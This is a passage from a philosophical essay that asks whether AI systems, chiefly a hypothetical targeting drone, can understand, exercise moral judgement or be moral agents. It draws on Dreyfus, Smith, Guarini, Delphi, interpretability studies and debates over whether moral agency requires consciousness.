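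Learning from action should help, because actions have consequences that expose errors. A robot that mistakes a picture of a cup for a real cup will close its gripper on paper. The drone gets much less such correction. If it holds its fire, it may film the man walking over with his hands up, or picking up a rifle. If it kills him, it will probably never get evidence that he was surrendering. Even good feedback doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the right connections. Sun and colleagues' robot arm had learned from images and movements, but spare furniture parts on the table still confused it.

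### What nobody can list

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI in the 1960s, thought that researchers had misunderstood human skill. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that skilled people rely on a background of bodily and social know-how that no list of facts could capture. People eating in a restaurant know how close to sit to the table, how loudly to talk, and what to do if the waiter drops a plate, but few could say when they learned any of it.

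Suppose engineers give a targeting program the rule that a man with raised hands is surrendering. They soon need exceptions for men who are stretching, hanging up washing or reaching for a ledge, and then exceptions to those exceptions, since a man hanging up washing may see the drone and keep his hands up to surrender. Every rule applies only in the right circumstances, and a further rule for recognising those circumstances has the same problem. Dreyfus, who drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, thought that experts don't work through such rules. An experienced soldier sees at once what the man is doing, partly because the soldier has a similar body and lives in the same world, where people hang up washing and carry guns.

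Dreyfus aimed much of this criticism at programs made of facts and rules. It doesn't apply in the same form to neural networks, because training adjusts the weights without anyone having to state the know-how. The success of neural networks even supports him, since progress in vision and language sped up after engineers stopped trying to write down the rules.

Dreyfus's point about relevance still applies. No two scenes are identical, so a network has to treat some differences as unimportant, and its training examples never fully determine which ones. People largely agree about what matters because they share bodies, needs and customs. By the early 1990s Dreyfus was using this point against neural networks, with a story about one trained to detect tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks were taken on a day with different weather from the others, and the network had learned to recognise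 the weather. The story may be a legend, but the documented cases of shortcuts show the same problem.

It is less clear now how much of the background a network can learn without a body. Language models handle many everyday situations that nobody listed for them, including burnt hamburgers, presumably because people have written so much about them. Text probably covers social know-how better than bodily know-how. People seldom write down how an exhausted man moves when he is trying to look harmless, because their readers already know. A network could learn some of this from film, but a soldier who has been exhausted and frightened also knows it from experience.

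Unlike Searle's argument, this one predicts that the drone will make mistakes. The drone should do worst with surrenders that any person would recognise but that look different from those in its training data, such as a man taking off his boots and sitting on them. Testers could film such scenes and count how often the drone misjudges them.

### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith's objection is partly that trained networks make mistakes and partly that they would still lack something if they made none. Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, developed a programming language in the 1980s whose programs could inspect their own workings. He expected AI to change the world about as much as the Scientific Revolution did, but in his 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he denied that any existing approach would lead to genuine intelligence.

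The book distinguishes reckoning from judgement. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk on the same subject, Smith describes reckoning as "the kind of calculative rationality that computers excel at". Judgement is dispassionate, deliberative thought that suits the situation and is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". By "dispassionate" he meant fair and open-minded, not indifferent. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who knew him for over thirty years, quotes his phrase "dispassionate passion" in her tribute, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. A good court judge, for example, has no stake in who wins but cares a great deal about getting the case right.

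Smith's argument starts with how anyone comes to find objects in the world. Programmers gave early AI programs a world they had already divided into objects with properties, such as a red block on a blue one. Smith called this step "registering" the world, and he thought it was the most important task of intelligence. The world has far more detail than any description of it, so registering a scene means leaving most of it out, and what people leave out depends on what they are trying to do. A medic may see the man at the trench as a casualty, an intelligence officer may see him as a source, and the man's own commander may see him as a deserter.

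Smith thought neural networks did better here than rule-based programs, because they work with huge numbers of weak correlations before naming anything. But engineers usually make them output one of a few labels. If the drone's labels are "fighting", "surrendering" and "civilian", its makers have decided in advance what kinds of people there are on a battlefield. Mitchell makes a similar point about language models, which receive the world "on a silver platter", as text written by people who have already registered it.

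A description can be wrong, and in Smith's view a system cannot judge unless it takes that possibility seriously. It has to distinguish the man from its representation of him, and accept that the representation is right only if it matches the man. Smith called this being committed to the world. For example, a driver whose map shows a bridge stops trusting the map if she finds only a river, because she wants to cross the real river and the map is only a means of doing so.

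Commitment requires a system to direct its thoughts at real things, tell those things apart from its representations of them, and distinguish what is actual from what is merely possible and what is impossible. The system must also see itself as a knower, or it could not think "I may be wrong about him". Finally, it must care. Mitchell quotes Smith as writing that the difference between right and wrong "must matter, to it".

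The drone's network learned very differently. Its loss measured the gap between its output and the label that someone had attached to each image. If that person had mislabelled a surrendering man as "fighting", training would have pushed the network's output towards "fighting". Only people could check the labels against what the men in the pictures were doing. The weights normally stay fixed once the drone is in use, so even this indirect correction stops. Smith wrote that most computer systems represent the world "in ways that matter to us, not to them".

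This matters even if the labels are usually right, because every registration leaves something out, and in an unusual case that may be the most important thing. A system that only reckons will return whichever label has the higher score, whereas a person committed to judging the man correctly might notice that neither "surrendering" nor "fighting" fits him very well, and look again.

Engineers could try to build in the second look by training the drone to detect scenes that fit none of its labels, then hold its fire and call an officer. If this worked, the drone would behave as a committed observer would. Smith would still deny that it was judging, because the detector would be one more representation and nothing would matter to the drone. But his argument would no longer predict mistakes, and would depend entirely on the claim that judging requires caring, which needs its own defence.

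Smith did not think that only people could judge, but in 2019 he saw no approach to AI that had even begun to address how a machine could do so, and Mitchell believes this is still true. Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning where a situation called for judgement, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect it of one another. An officer who approves every strike with a confidence figure above 95% would be an example of both.

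### A standard few people meet

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk objected in 2023 that Smith's standard is an ideal, and Smith himself admitted that people often fall short of it. If they do, soldiers' capacity for judgement is a weak argument for always keeping a soldier in charge. We would also need to know how often soldiers exercise judgement, what happens when they don't, and whether the results are worse than a machine's. Machines are not cruel or selfish, at least for now, so people might sometimes be better off leaving a decision to one, even a decision that seems to call for judgement. The man with the white shirt, for example, mainly needs not to be shot, whether or not the soldier or machine facing him is committed to the world.

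Pamuk also pointed out that Smith provides no way to tell which tasks need judgement. Much of the work people do is closer to reckoning, and a task may start to look like reckoning only after machines do it well. In the eighteenth century, people treated feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, but came to regard calculation as mindless once machines could do it. Under one possible test, which she drew from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's work, political decisions need judgement and purely technical ones do not. But Coeckelbergh thinks that issues with AI are almost always political, so the test would classify nearly every use of AI as needing judgement.

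She added that Smith assumed a particular view of ethics without defending it. Utilitarians think the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. On that view, a moral choice is a very large calculation, and a machine with enough data might do it better than a person. A defender of Smith could answer that someone has to decide what counts as a harm before anyone can add up harms, and that making this decision involves registering the world.

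Pamuk's objection is convincing about when to use a system. Smith advised that, until AI is genuinely intelligent, people should use it only if they are ready to take responsibility for every category, inference and piece of data in it. Nobody could honestly do that for billions of weights, so the advice would rule out nearly every large network, including ones that save lives. But the objection does not affect his account of judgement. A soldier who panics and shoots a surrendering man has failed to judge, and may realise it a minute later. In Smith's terms, a network that makes the same mistake has not failed in its judgement, because it does not judge at all.

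### Spiders and ants

All these arguments depend on what happens inside a machine, and researchers can now examine some of it. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* claims that large language models have "fatally undermined" Searle's Chinese room argument. Evidence about how the models produce their answers might undermine it, but their fluency alone could not, because Searle already assumes perfect answers.

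In an early experiment in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "D3, C5", without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The model learned to predict legal moves. Using probes, the researchers could identify from its internal activity which squares held black discs, which held white ones and which were empty. When they altered this activity to match a different board, the model's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on that board. The model had evidently learned more than which moves tend to follow others. But it was small, and an Othello square has only three possible states, whereas nobody could list every possible state of a battlefield.

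In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported on Anthropic's much larger Claude models. They looked for internal states that a model was ready to put into words, whether or not it did so. In each layer of the model, a long list of numbers, *h*, represents what it has computed at each token. The researchers worked out how a tiny change in *h* would alter the numbers in the final layer, for that token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, *J*. Apart from a rescaling step, they then calculated:

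word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

Here *W* is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for each possible token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that *h* would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point.

In one test, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. The word "spider" was in neither the question nor the answer, but scored highly in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" part of the model's activity with "ant", the answer changed to 6. In 50 such tests, a swap produced the answer that fitted the new word 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

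The model could also use the same state to answer different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a wider set of tests, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps.

Other processing did not depend on these states. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", it named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues compare the reportable states to a global workspace, which in one theory of the brain is a small store of information that many specialised processes share. They take no position on phenomenal consciousness.

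Anthropic was studying its own models, so outside assessments of the work matter. It published invited comments as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the central findings in another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but not the results on poetry and arithmetic. He thought his own errors or a weaker model might explain the difference. In his version of the spider test, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken step, so the test did not show that the model had used that step. Researchers from Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit, considered the evidence for specially accessible states strong, but were not yet convinced that these states form a single workspace.

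The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a language model just matches the wording of a question to the wording of an answer. Some of its states stand for spiders, at least in the sense that they carry information about spiders and affect what the model does with it. A defender of Searle can accept all this. The man in the room might follow one rule to write a certain character on a slip of paper and another to look up that character in a table of leg counts. If someone replaced the slip with one that meant "ant", he would hand out the symbol for 6 and understand no more than before.

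The strength of this defence depends on what gives a symbol its content. If content comes from how a system uses the symbol and what the symbol is connected to in the world, the swaps are direct evidence of content. If it comes from some special power of brains, as Searle believed without explaining what the power was, no experiment of this kind could detect it. The more a model's states do, the more Searle's defenders need to explain what else a state would have to do to be about spiders.

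A defender of Smith would accept that the model represents spiders but ask whether it holds that representation accountable to anything. After the swap, the model answered 6 even though the question still mentioned webs. This is weak evidence that it doesn't, because the researchers forced the swap at every token and gave the model no chance to recover, and a person whose brain someone had altered might not notice the mismatch either.

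Other findings are more favourable to the model. Words such as "fake" appeared among its internal states when it read fabricated search results, and "damn" appeared after it failed to suppress a thought as instructed. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, regard findings of this kind as preliminary signs of self-monitoring. Smith's requirements included keeping track of one's mistakes, but also caring about them. It is hard to think of an experiment that would distinguish a state that matters to a model from one that only affects its output.

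### The man turns back

Suppose the man with the white shirt turns round halfway and runs back towards the trench, where a wounded friend is calling. If he is trying to escape, he loses the law's protection. The label "surrendering" was right a moment ago, and the drone has to determine whether it still is.

In Searle's view, the drone did not understand surrender when its label was right, and will not understand it if the next label is right too. For Harnad, it depends on what the label is connected to. If it is connected to the white shirt, the drone will keep the label as long as the man holds the shirt, but if it is connected to walking forward with raised hands, the drone will drop the label when he turns. Neither feature is a good guide to whether he has given up. Dreyfus would expect a nearby soldier to see immediately that the man is going back for his friend, since soldiers go back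 for their friends. A network might have learned this from film or text, but only if its training included enough such scenes and it picked up the right features of them.

Smith's account is most relevant to this moment, because for a few seconds none of the labels fits the man well. Someone with good judgement would keep watching and consider that he might be doing something not on the list. A system could do much the same by waiting, provided it detected that no label fitted well.

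Some evidence suggests that ambiguity in a network's input can be lost in its later layers. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a blend of two country names, the early layers reflected the blend's proportions. From about 38% of the way through the network, the activity usually matched one country or the other, even when the blend was nearly equal. This may not be a defect, since human perception also tends to settle on one reading of an ambiguous scene. But if a targeting system worked this way, an officer who examined only its later layers might find no sign that the case had been close.

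The officer would also have trouble interpreting what the method found. It lists words without the relations between them, and it can miss concepts that have no single-token name. An officer who found "man", "rifle" and "surrender" near the top of the list could not tell whether the system represented a man surrendering his rifle or a man aiming a rifle at someone trying to surrender.

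## Can moral judgement be learned from examples if it cannot be written as rules?

A soldier who holds his fire because his target is running back for a wounded friend may be unable to state a rule that covers the case. Many philosophers reject codifiability, the claim that someone could write out moral judgement as a complete set of rules that a person without judgement could apply. If they are right, and if computers can only follow rules, no computer could replicate the soldier's judgement. But engineers train neural networks on examples, and a network might learn from those examples judgement that nobody can write down as rules.

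### Exceptions and reversals

Aristotle thought general statements about conduct hold only for the most part. Legislators have to write laws in general terms, so a law will sometimes give the wrong result in a case they did not foresee. A fair judge should then decide as the legislators would have if they had known about the case. Aristotle compared this kind of fairness to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of a stone. He thought young people could be good at geometry but not yet wise, because practical wisdom, the ability to decide well in particular cases, comes from experience.

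In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell described virtue as a way of seeing a situation. When a kind person notices that a friend's joke is hiding distress, she already sees that she ought to stay. Someone else may believe all the same rules about kindness and miss the distress. If anyone tried to turn her outlook into rules, McDowell argued, there would always be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". He also denied that her judgements need a rule behind them to be consistent. Even continuing the series 2, 4, 6 depends on a shared sense of how to go on in the same way, since a pupil could misread any written instruction.

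Generalists think morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists deny this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, holds that a feature can count for an act in one case and against an act in another. For example, we usually have a reason to do something if it would give someone pleasure. But if a guard enjoys beating a prisoner, his pleasure makes the beating worse.

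This kind of reversal is harder for generalists to explain than an ordinary exception. Most people think lying is wrong but would approve of lying to Nazis about where Jewish families were, an example from Neuroscience News' *How People Judge Good From Bad*. A generalist can say that the dishonesty still counted against the lie, but saving the families counted for more. That explanation doesn't work for the guard, whose pleasure doesn't seem to count in favour of the beating at all.

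The generalist can refine the principle instead, so that only pleasure in something harmless counts in favour of an act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a similar move, adding an exception for self-defence to the principle against killing. Particularists expect every refined principle to meet a new counterexample. Even a correct list of relevant features would not be a complete code, because someone would still have to weigh those features against one another.

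### Two meanings of "code"

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, used these ideas to argue against autonomous weapons:

1. Moral judgement cannot be codified.
2. Machines can only follow codes.
3. So machines cannot replicate moral judgement.

They meant this to hold "for future iterations of AI into perpetuity". They mentioned consciousness and practical wisdom as things judgement might require instead of a code, but did not commit to a view. The paper's other argument, about acting for the right reasons, would apply even to a machine that always did the right thing.

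The claim that moral judgement cannot be codified has support beyond particularism. Purves and colleagues point out that many philosophers who believe in principles also leave room for judgement. John Stuart Mill wrote that nobody could write rules of conduct that needed no exceptions. W. D. Ross, who thought people have several basic duties, offered no formula for cases where the duties conflict.

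MacIntosh (2016) takes nearly the opposite view in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, which defends autonomous weapons. He argues that much of law and morality consists of people trying to make themselves follow rules, which robots could apply without bias or exhaustion. He thinks perception is harder to automate. A program can diagnose an illness from a list of symptoms more easily than it can see that a patient is in pain. But MacIntosh also describes a rival conception of law as a continuing argument about ambiguous rules. Even then, he thinks machines could take over some parts of law, such as parking enforcement. Judging proportionality seems much more like taking part in that continuing argument than like enforcing parking rules.

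The claim that machines can only follow codes is more doubtful. A network follows exact instructions when it multiplies inputs by weights and when training adjusts the weights. But as Guarini notes, these instructions "are not substantive moral rules". None of them is about killing or promises, and nobody wrote the moral policy that results from them.

Purves and colleagues could reply that a trained network's weights are a code, because someone could do the drone's arithmetic by hand without using any moral judgement. So if the network's verdicts always matched those of a wise person, moral judgement could be codified, though the code would consist of billions of numbers.

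This reply is correct, but it doesn't make the argument work, because "code" has to mean the same thing in both premises. If a code is a set of principles that a person could learn and use, the counterexamples are good evidence that moral judgement has no code, but a network doesn't need one. If a code is any finite procedure, machines do follow codes, but counterexamples to short principles don't show that all longer procedures would fail. A finite procedure can also cover infinitely many cases, as the rules of addition do.

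The argument therefore does not rule out a machine that could match human moral judgement. Dancy, whom Purves and colleagues cite in support of their view, once suggested that neural networks might help his case by showing how people learn right from wrong without principles. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith had objected that if right acts share no pattern, nobody could learn from a few of them to recognise others.

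### Learning from Jack and Jill

Paul Churchland, in *Rules*, proposes that people's moral knowledge already consists of the strengths of connections between brain cells, which experience adjusts much as training adjusts a neural network's weights. As an illustration, he describes a small network that sorts pictures of faces into five emotions. It has 327,680 connections between its 4,096 input cells and its 80 middle cells. The network can tell a bored face from a sad one, though few people could state a rule for doing so.

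On this view, a person understands a new situation by matching it to a prototype, a familiar kind of situation learned from earlier cases. For example, a schoolchild sees Johnny trying to take a banana out of the lunch bag next to Michael, takes this for theft, and tells Johnny off within a second. The child may be wrong, since Michael may have stolen the banana from Johnny earlier. A different prototype may fit better if more facts come out.

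One of Churchland's examples is his family's Aunt Betty, who lost all use of language after a stroke. She could not understand or express a single rule, but she still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. Her case is good evidence that people can use moral knowledge without putting it into words, but weaker evidence that they can acquire it that way, because she had spent decades learning with the help of language before the stroke.

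*Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes how the philosopher Marcello Guarini tried to teach a neural network to classify moral cases. He trained the first version, from 2006, on 22 short cases. In one permissible case, Jack kills Jill and saves innocent lives; in an impermissible one, he kills her and makes a lot of money. The network was fairly good at classifying 38 further cases, but it could not give a reason or state a principle. It could also become biased for or against men or women unless Jack and Jill appeared in matching training cases.

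*Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes a larger network with 24 units in its middle layer. The network received each case one phrase at a time, such as "Jill", "kills", "Jack" and "in self defense", and kept a record of its earlier processing. Its output was close to 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267. During training he supplied a verdict on each unfinished case as well as on the complete one, because some networks could not learn from the final verdicts alone.

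The network generalised well in at least one respect. Its training included only four cases of killing to escape an imposed burden and four of letting someone die for the same reason. In testing, it classified all 33 cases of this kind of killing as impermissible and all 33 cases of letting someone die for this reason as permissible, matching the labels.

Guarini then tested what each phrase contributed. The network classified "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible, although every training case had also included a motive or a consequence. When he replaced the verb with a blank and left only the phrase about freedom from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. This suggests that killing pushed the output towards "impermissible" and freedom from a burden pushed it towards "permissible". He concluded that the network had learned something like principles, in which a feature always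 counts in the same direction but by an amount that varies with the case.

That result makes the network poor evidence for Dancy's view, but not strong evidence against it. Guarini chose the labels, and a different set might have taught the network a reversal. The cases were also built from very few phrases, each of which already contained much of the judgement. A soldier has to work out from a confused scene whether someone is acting in self-defence, but the network received "in self defense" as an input. McDowell would say that whoever wrote the sentence had already perceived what was morally relevant.

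### Delphi

Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, tried the same approach on a far larger scale. They trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, taken unchanged from existing collections. The judgements came from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Users could type in a situation and receive a verdict such as "it's wrong".

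Delphi could handle many exceptions that nobody had listed for it. *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023) gives the example of killing a bear to save your child, which Delphi distinguished from killing one for a worse reason. When people checked a sample of its answers, they accepted up to 92%, compared with about 52% for GPT-3, a much larger language model with no special training in moral judgements.

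Other answers were inconsistent. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Delphi had told the psychologist Joseph Austerweil that he should kill one person to save 100 others, but that he should not do so to save 101. Hardly any moral view could justify both answers, because saving one more life can't make the killing worse. Despite its high score on ordinary questions, Delphi had evidently not learned to weigh the number of lives reliably.

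Some objections to Delphi may still apply to current language models. These models are far more capable than Delphi, which is an old system, but a more capable model might only match the labels it was trained on more accurately.

### What the labels leave out

One objection is that the crowdworkers' verdicts may be the wrong ones to learn from. Nobody elected these workers, and few of them are likely to have commanded troops or lived under bombardment. Labels can also hide disagreement. If 60% of raters find an act acceptable and the engineers record only the majority view, the data leaves out the views of the other 40%.

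Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of how people judge, not as an authority on what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that this distinction fails once a system gives verdicts, because the verdicts create and reinforce norms even if they are based on a diverse sample of people. A nurse who reads "it's okay" on a hospital screen will probably take it as advice rather than as a prediction of what crowdworkers would say.

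Engineers could choose raters more carefully and report how much the raters disagree. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* proposes a method for allocating donated kidneys that combines principles with human judgements and is meant to avoid errors caused by ignorance, confusion and bias. MacIntosh argues that designers can work without the pressure of a real emergency, consult interest groups and have others check for bias. These steps could produce better labels, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a bias and whom to consult.

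Even labels that everyone accepted could be wrong. A biopsy can show that a doctor mislabelled a scan used to train a tumour-detecting network, but no comparable test exists for a moral verdict. Delphi's 92% therefore measures agreement with people, which is the same as correctness only if right and wrong depend on what those people think. Testers can still find some errors without settling what morality is. Delphi's answers about 100 and 101 lives were inconsistent, so testers could tell that it had made a mistake without knowing which answer was wrong. But a network could pass every such test of consistency and still be unjust.

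This matters most when nearly everyone in a society is wrong. Suppose 95% of the people supplying labels approved of slavery. A network that condemned it would match only 5% of the labels, and training would treat that answer as an error. Yet some people raised in slave-owning societies came to reject slavery, partly because they listened to enslaved people and partly because they noticed that they could not justify treating them differently from anyone else.

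A network may contain some material for criticism of this kind. Guarini based some of his cases on a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that you may disconnect yourself, and that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Guarini labelled it permissible to let someone die to escape such a burden, but impermissible to kill for that purpose.

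He then examined how the trained network represented one case of killing, which was meant to resemble the abortion of a difficult pregnancy after rape. The network classified the case as impermissible, as it had been trained to do. But the pattern the case produced in the middle layer was closer to those of the permissible cases, by a measure of distance that allows for how widely each group is spread. Guarini took no side on abortion. He suggested that something similar might happen when a person sees a likeness between two cases they have always judged differently, and then reconsiders.

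His network could not reconsider anything because it had no further process to detect the conflict. An engineer could add one, and a language model can already state a principle and compare it with cases. But detecting a conflict doesn't determine which verdict to change. Someone who accepts that the cases are alike could decide that abortion after rape is permissible or that disconnecting the violinist is wrong.

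Learning from examples is also difficult when a new case is unlike any of them. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* describes a system that solved moral problems by comparing them with stored cases. Each of the methods tested was likely to find the right answer if even one stored case matched the new one. That is encouraging for common problems, but some of the most serious decisions have no match. When hospitals began using ventilators in the 1950s, doctors had patients whose hearts were still beating although their brains had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed a new criterion of death to deal with such cases. A network that had learned to sort patients into "alive" and "dead" would have put these patients in one of those two categories.

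Defenders of machine learning can point out that people learn morality from examples too. Children do not choose their parents, and may absorb their prejudices along with their kindness. Churchland adds that people often force a new case into the wrong prototype, and that some refuse to see their mistake. Learning from other people's verdicts therefore cannot by itself disqualify a network, because it would also disqualify every person.

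But children learn from more than other people's judgements. A girl who takes a boy's banana sees him cry, and may later have her own lunch stolen. She can ask why stealing is wrong and argue with the answer, and occasionally her parents change their minds. Delphi learned mainly from descriptions of situations and people's judgements of them. This difference is a reason to doubt systems like Delphi, but it doesn't prove that machines cannot learn moral judgement, because engineers could give a network more of the experience a child gets.

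### Noon or night

Proportionality shows how much of a moral decision better prediction could improve. Suppose a commander is considering whether to bomb a bridge at noon to delay an enemy's ammunition. Her staff give her these estimates:

| Question | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| How likely is the bomb to destroy the bridge? | 80% |
| How long would that delay the ammunition? | 2 days |
| How likely is a bus with 20 civilians to be crossing? | 30% |
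| How likely is a family of four beside the bridge to be at home? | 50% |
| What share of the civilians present would die? | 50% |

The expected delay is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 days. The expected number of civilian deaths is (0.3 × 20 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 4 × 0.5), or 4. A network might estimate all these quantities better than the staff, and investigators could check many of its estimates against what happened in similar attacks.

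The commander still has to decide whether four deaths would be excessive for a delay of 1.6 days. Suppose she thinks an attack is excessive if it kills more than two civilians for each day of delay. She would accept up to 3.2 deaths, so she would call off the attack. A colleague whose limit is three civilians a day would accept up to 4.8, so he would order it. Real commanders don't use such a crude formula, but these two could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about the attack.

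Better estimates can sometimes make the commanders' disagreement irrelevant. Suppose that waiting until night would reduce the expected deaths to one, but some ammunition would get across first, so the expected delay would fall to one day. Both commanders would accept that strike. Attacking at noon instead would add 0.6 days of expected delay and three expected deaths, or five deaths for each extra day, which is over both their limits. The law also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. A system that found the night option could therefore save lives without settling where the limit should be.

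Some value judgements are hidden in the arithmetic. Using the expected number of deaths treats a 30% chance of killing ten people on the bus as equivalent to killing three people for certain, but a commander might reasonably think one of these is worse. The table also leaves out anyone who might die later because an ambulance could not cross the river. Someone has to decide whether to count such deaths, and how remote a death must be before it is excluded.

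Purves and colleagues distinguish empirical, practical and moral mistakes. Failing to notice the bus would be an empirical mistake, and dropping the bomb too late would be a practical one. Setting the wrong limit would be a moral mistake, and better cameras on the drone would not correct it.

Engineers might try to teach a network the limit by training it on past strikes that commanders labelled "excessive" or "not excessive". If half of the commanders used a limit of two lives a day and half used three, they would split evenly over the noon strike. The network would minimise its loss by giving a 50% probability that the strike was excessive. That would be a perfectly calibrated prediction of a randomly chosen commander's label, but it would not help anyone decide which half was right. If all the labels came from the colleague with the higher limit, the network could approve the strike with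 nearly 100% confidence. The engineers would have chosen a limit when they chose whose labels to use, perhaps without realising it.

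## Does moral judgement require consciousness?

The commander who would accept two civilian deaths for each day of delay probably knows what grief feels like. A network that learned her limit from her past decisions could give the same answers, but as far as anyone can tell it has never felt anything. Some philosophers think that something that feels nothing cannot judge, so they take the property X in the argument from mind to be consciousness.

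In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "consciousness". Information is access conscious if it is available for reasoning and action. For example, a triage nurse who sees that a patient's skin has turned grey can report it, remember it, and move him up the queue. Seeing grey skin also feels like something to her, and this is phenomenal consciousness. A hospital computer with a camera might use the patient's skin colour for all the same purposes without experiencing it. Anthropic's researchers found internal states in Claude that the model could put into words and use to answer several different questions, and these arguably come close to access consciousness. The dispute is about whether moral judgement also requires phenomenal consciousness.

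Most of the arguments are about moral agents, which can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what they do. Being a moral agent involves more than judging, since a historian can judge that a massacre was wrong without being able to do anything about it. An argument that moral agents need experience is therefore relevant here only if they need it to judge, rather than to be responsible.

### Shame, pain and the colour red

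According to Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, philosophers usually require a moral agent to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong requires understanding concepts such as "wrong", grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying the principle correctly in clear cases. For example, someone who knows that killing is wrong must also see that firing a loaded gun at a person's head falls under that principle. Himma thinks that all of these abilities presuppose experience, even though the requirements don't mention it, and that deliberating about reasons does too.

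His clearest argument is that praise and blame are rational responses only to beings that can feel emotions like pride and shame, so it would be irrational to censure a computer. This may well be right about punishment, but it is an argument about responsibility. He would need a separate argument to show that deliberation requires consciousness, because it isn't obvious why comparing the reasons for two treatments has to feel like anything.

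In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves identically, but has no experience. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that such a being could not be a moral agent because it would lack sentience, which she defines as the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain.

1. To act for a moral reason, one has to value something.
2. Only beings that can feel can value anything.
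3. Zombies and algorithms feel nothing.
4. So they cannot act for moral reasons.

One of Véliz's examples is a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy groceries. A person might help because the woman's arms ache. The robot has no idea what aching arms feel like and no desire to relieve them, so her struggle only triggers an instruction. Véliz thinks the robot also lacks autonomy, meaning the ability to govern itself by values it can reflect on and endorse. A killer robot cannot consider the consequences of its attacks and become a pacifist. A zombie might appear to do so, but pacifism would not be its own goal, because it could not feel approval of pacifism.

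Some of these examples don't depend on feeling. The killer robot cannot become a pacifist because its makers gave it no way to revise its goal. A more flexible program might do so in response to an argument while still feeling nothing. Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. That fairly describes a spam filter, but it is less obviously true of a language model that withdraws a recommendation when a doctor mentions an allergy. Véliz could answer that the allergy is just another input to the model and does not matter to it. Her argument therefore depends on the second premise, that only beings that can feel can value anything.

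Sentimentalists hold that moral concepts depend on emotions. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) discusses a version by the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, who imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of anything she touches. She could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But Rodogno thinks she could not grasp the connection between certain colours and feeling calm or tired, because that connection depends on how the colours look. He thinks someone who had never felt a moral emotion would likewise miss part of what "wrong" means.

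### A robot without feelings

Semler rejects all these arguments. She imagines a team of philosophers and computer scientists who can give a robot any capacity except experience, and asks whether they could still make it a moral agent. She considers access consciousness necessary, so the robot would have that. It would also need moral concepts, moral understanding, and the ability to act and to respond to moral reasons.

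On the standard theory of action, an act is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler points out that many of these states don't feel like anything. A woman can believe that Switzerland is a country without ever thinking about it, and the belief still leads her to take her passport to Zurich. Wanting a marker in order to write on a whiteboard doesn't have to feel like anything either.

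The best objection is that the woman wants the marker only because she wants to teach, and wants to teach only because teaching is satisfying. Semler replies that the satisfaction, if it comes at all, comes later and is not part of wanting the marker. This seems right about that one desire, but the woman feels many other things, so Véliz could still argue that a being that had never felt anything would not want anything. But many philosophers define a desire by its role in producing action, and by that definition the robot could have one.

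Semler thinks that having a moral concept means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. People who have never touched sandpaper can know that it is rough. When we think about someone else's pain, we use a concept of pain that doesn't require us to feel it. The robot would know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

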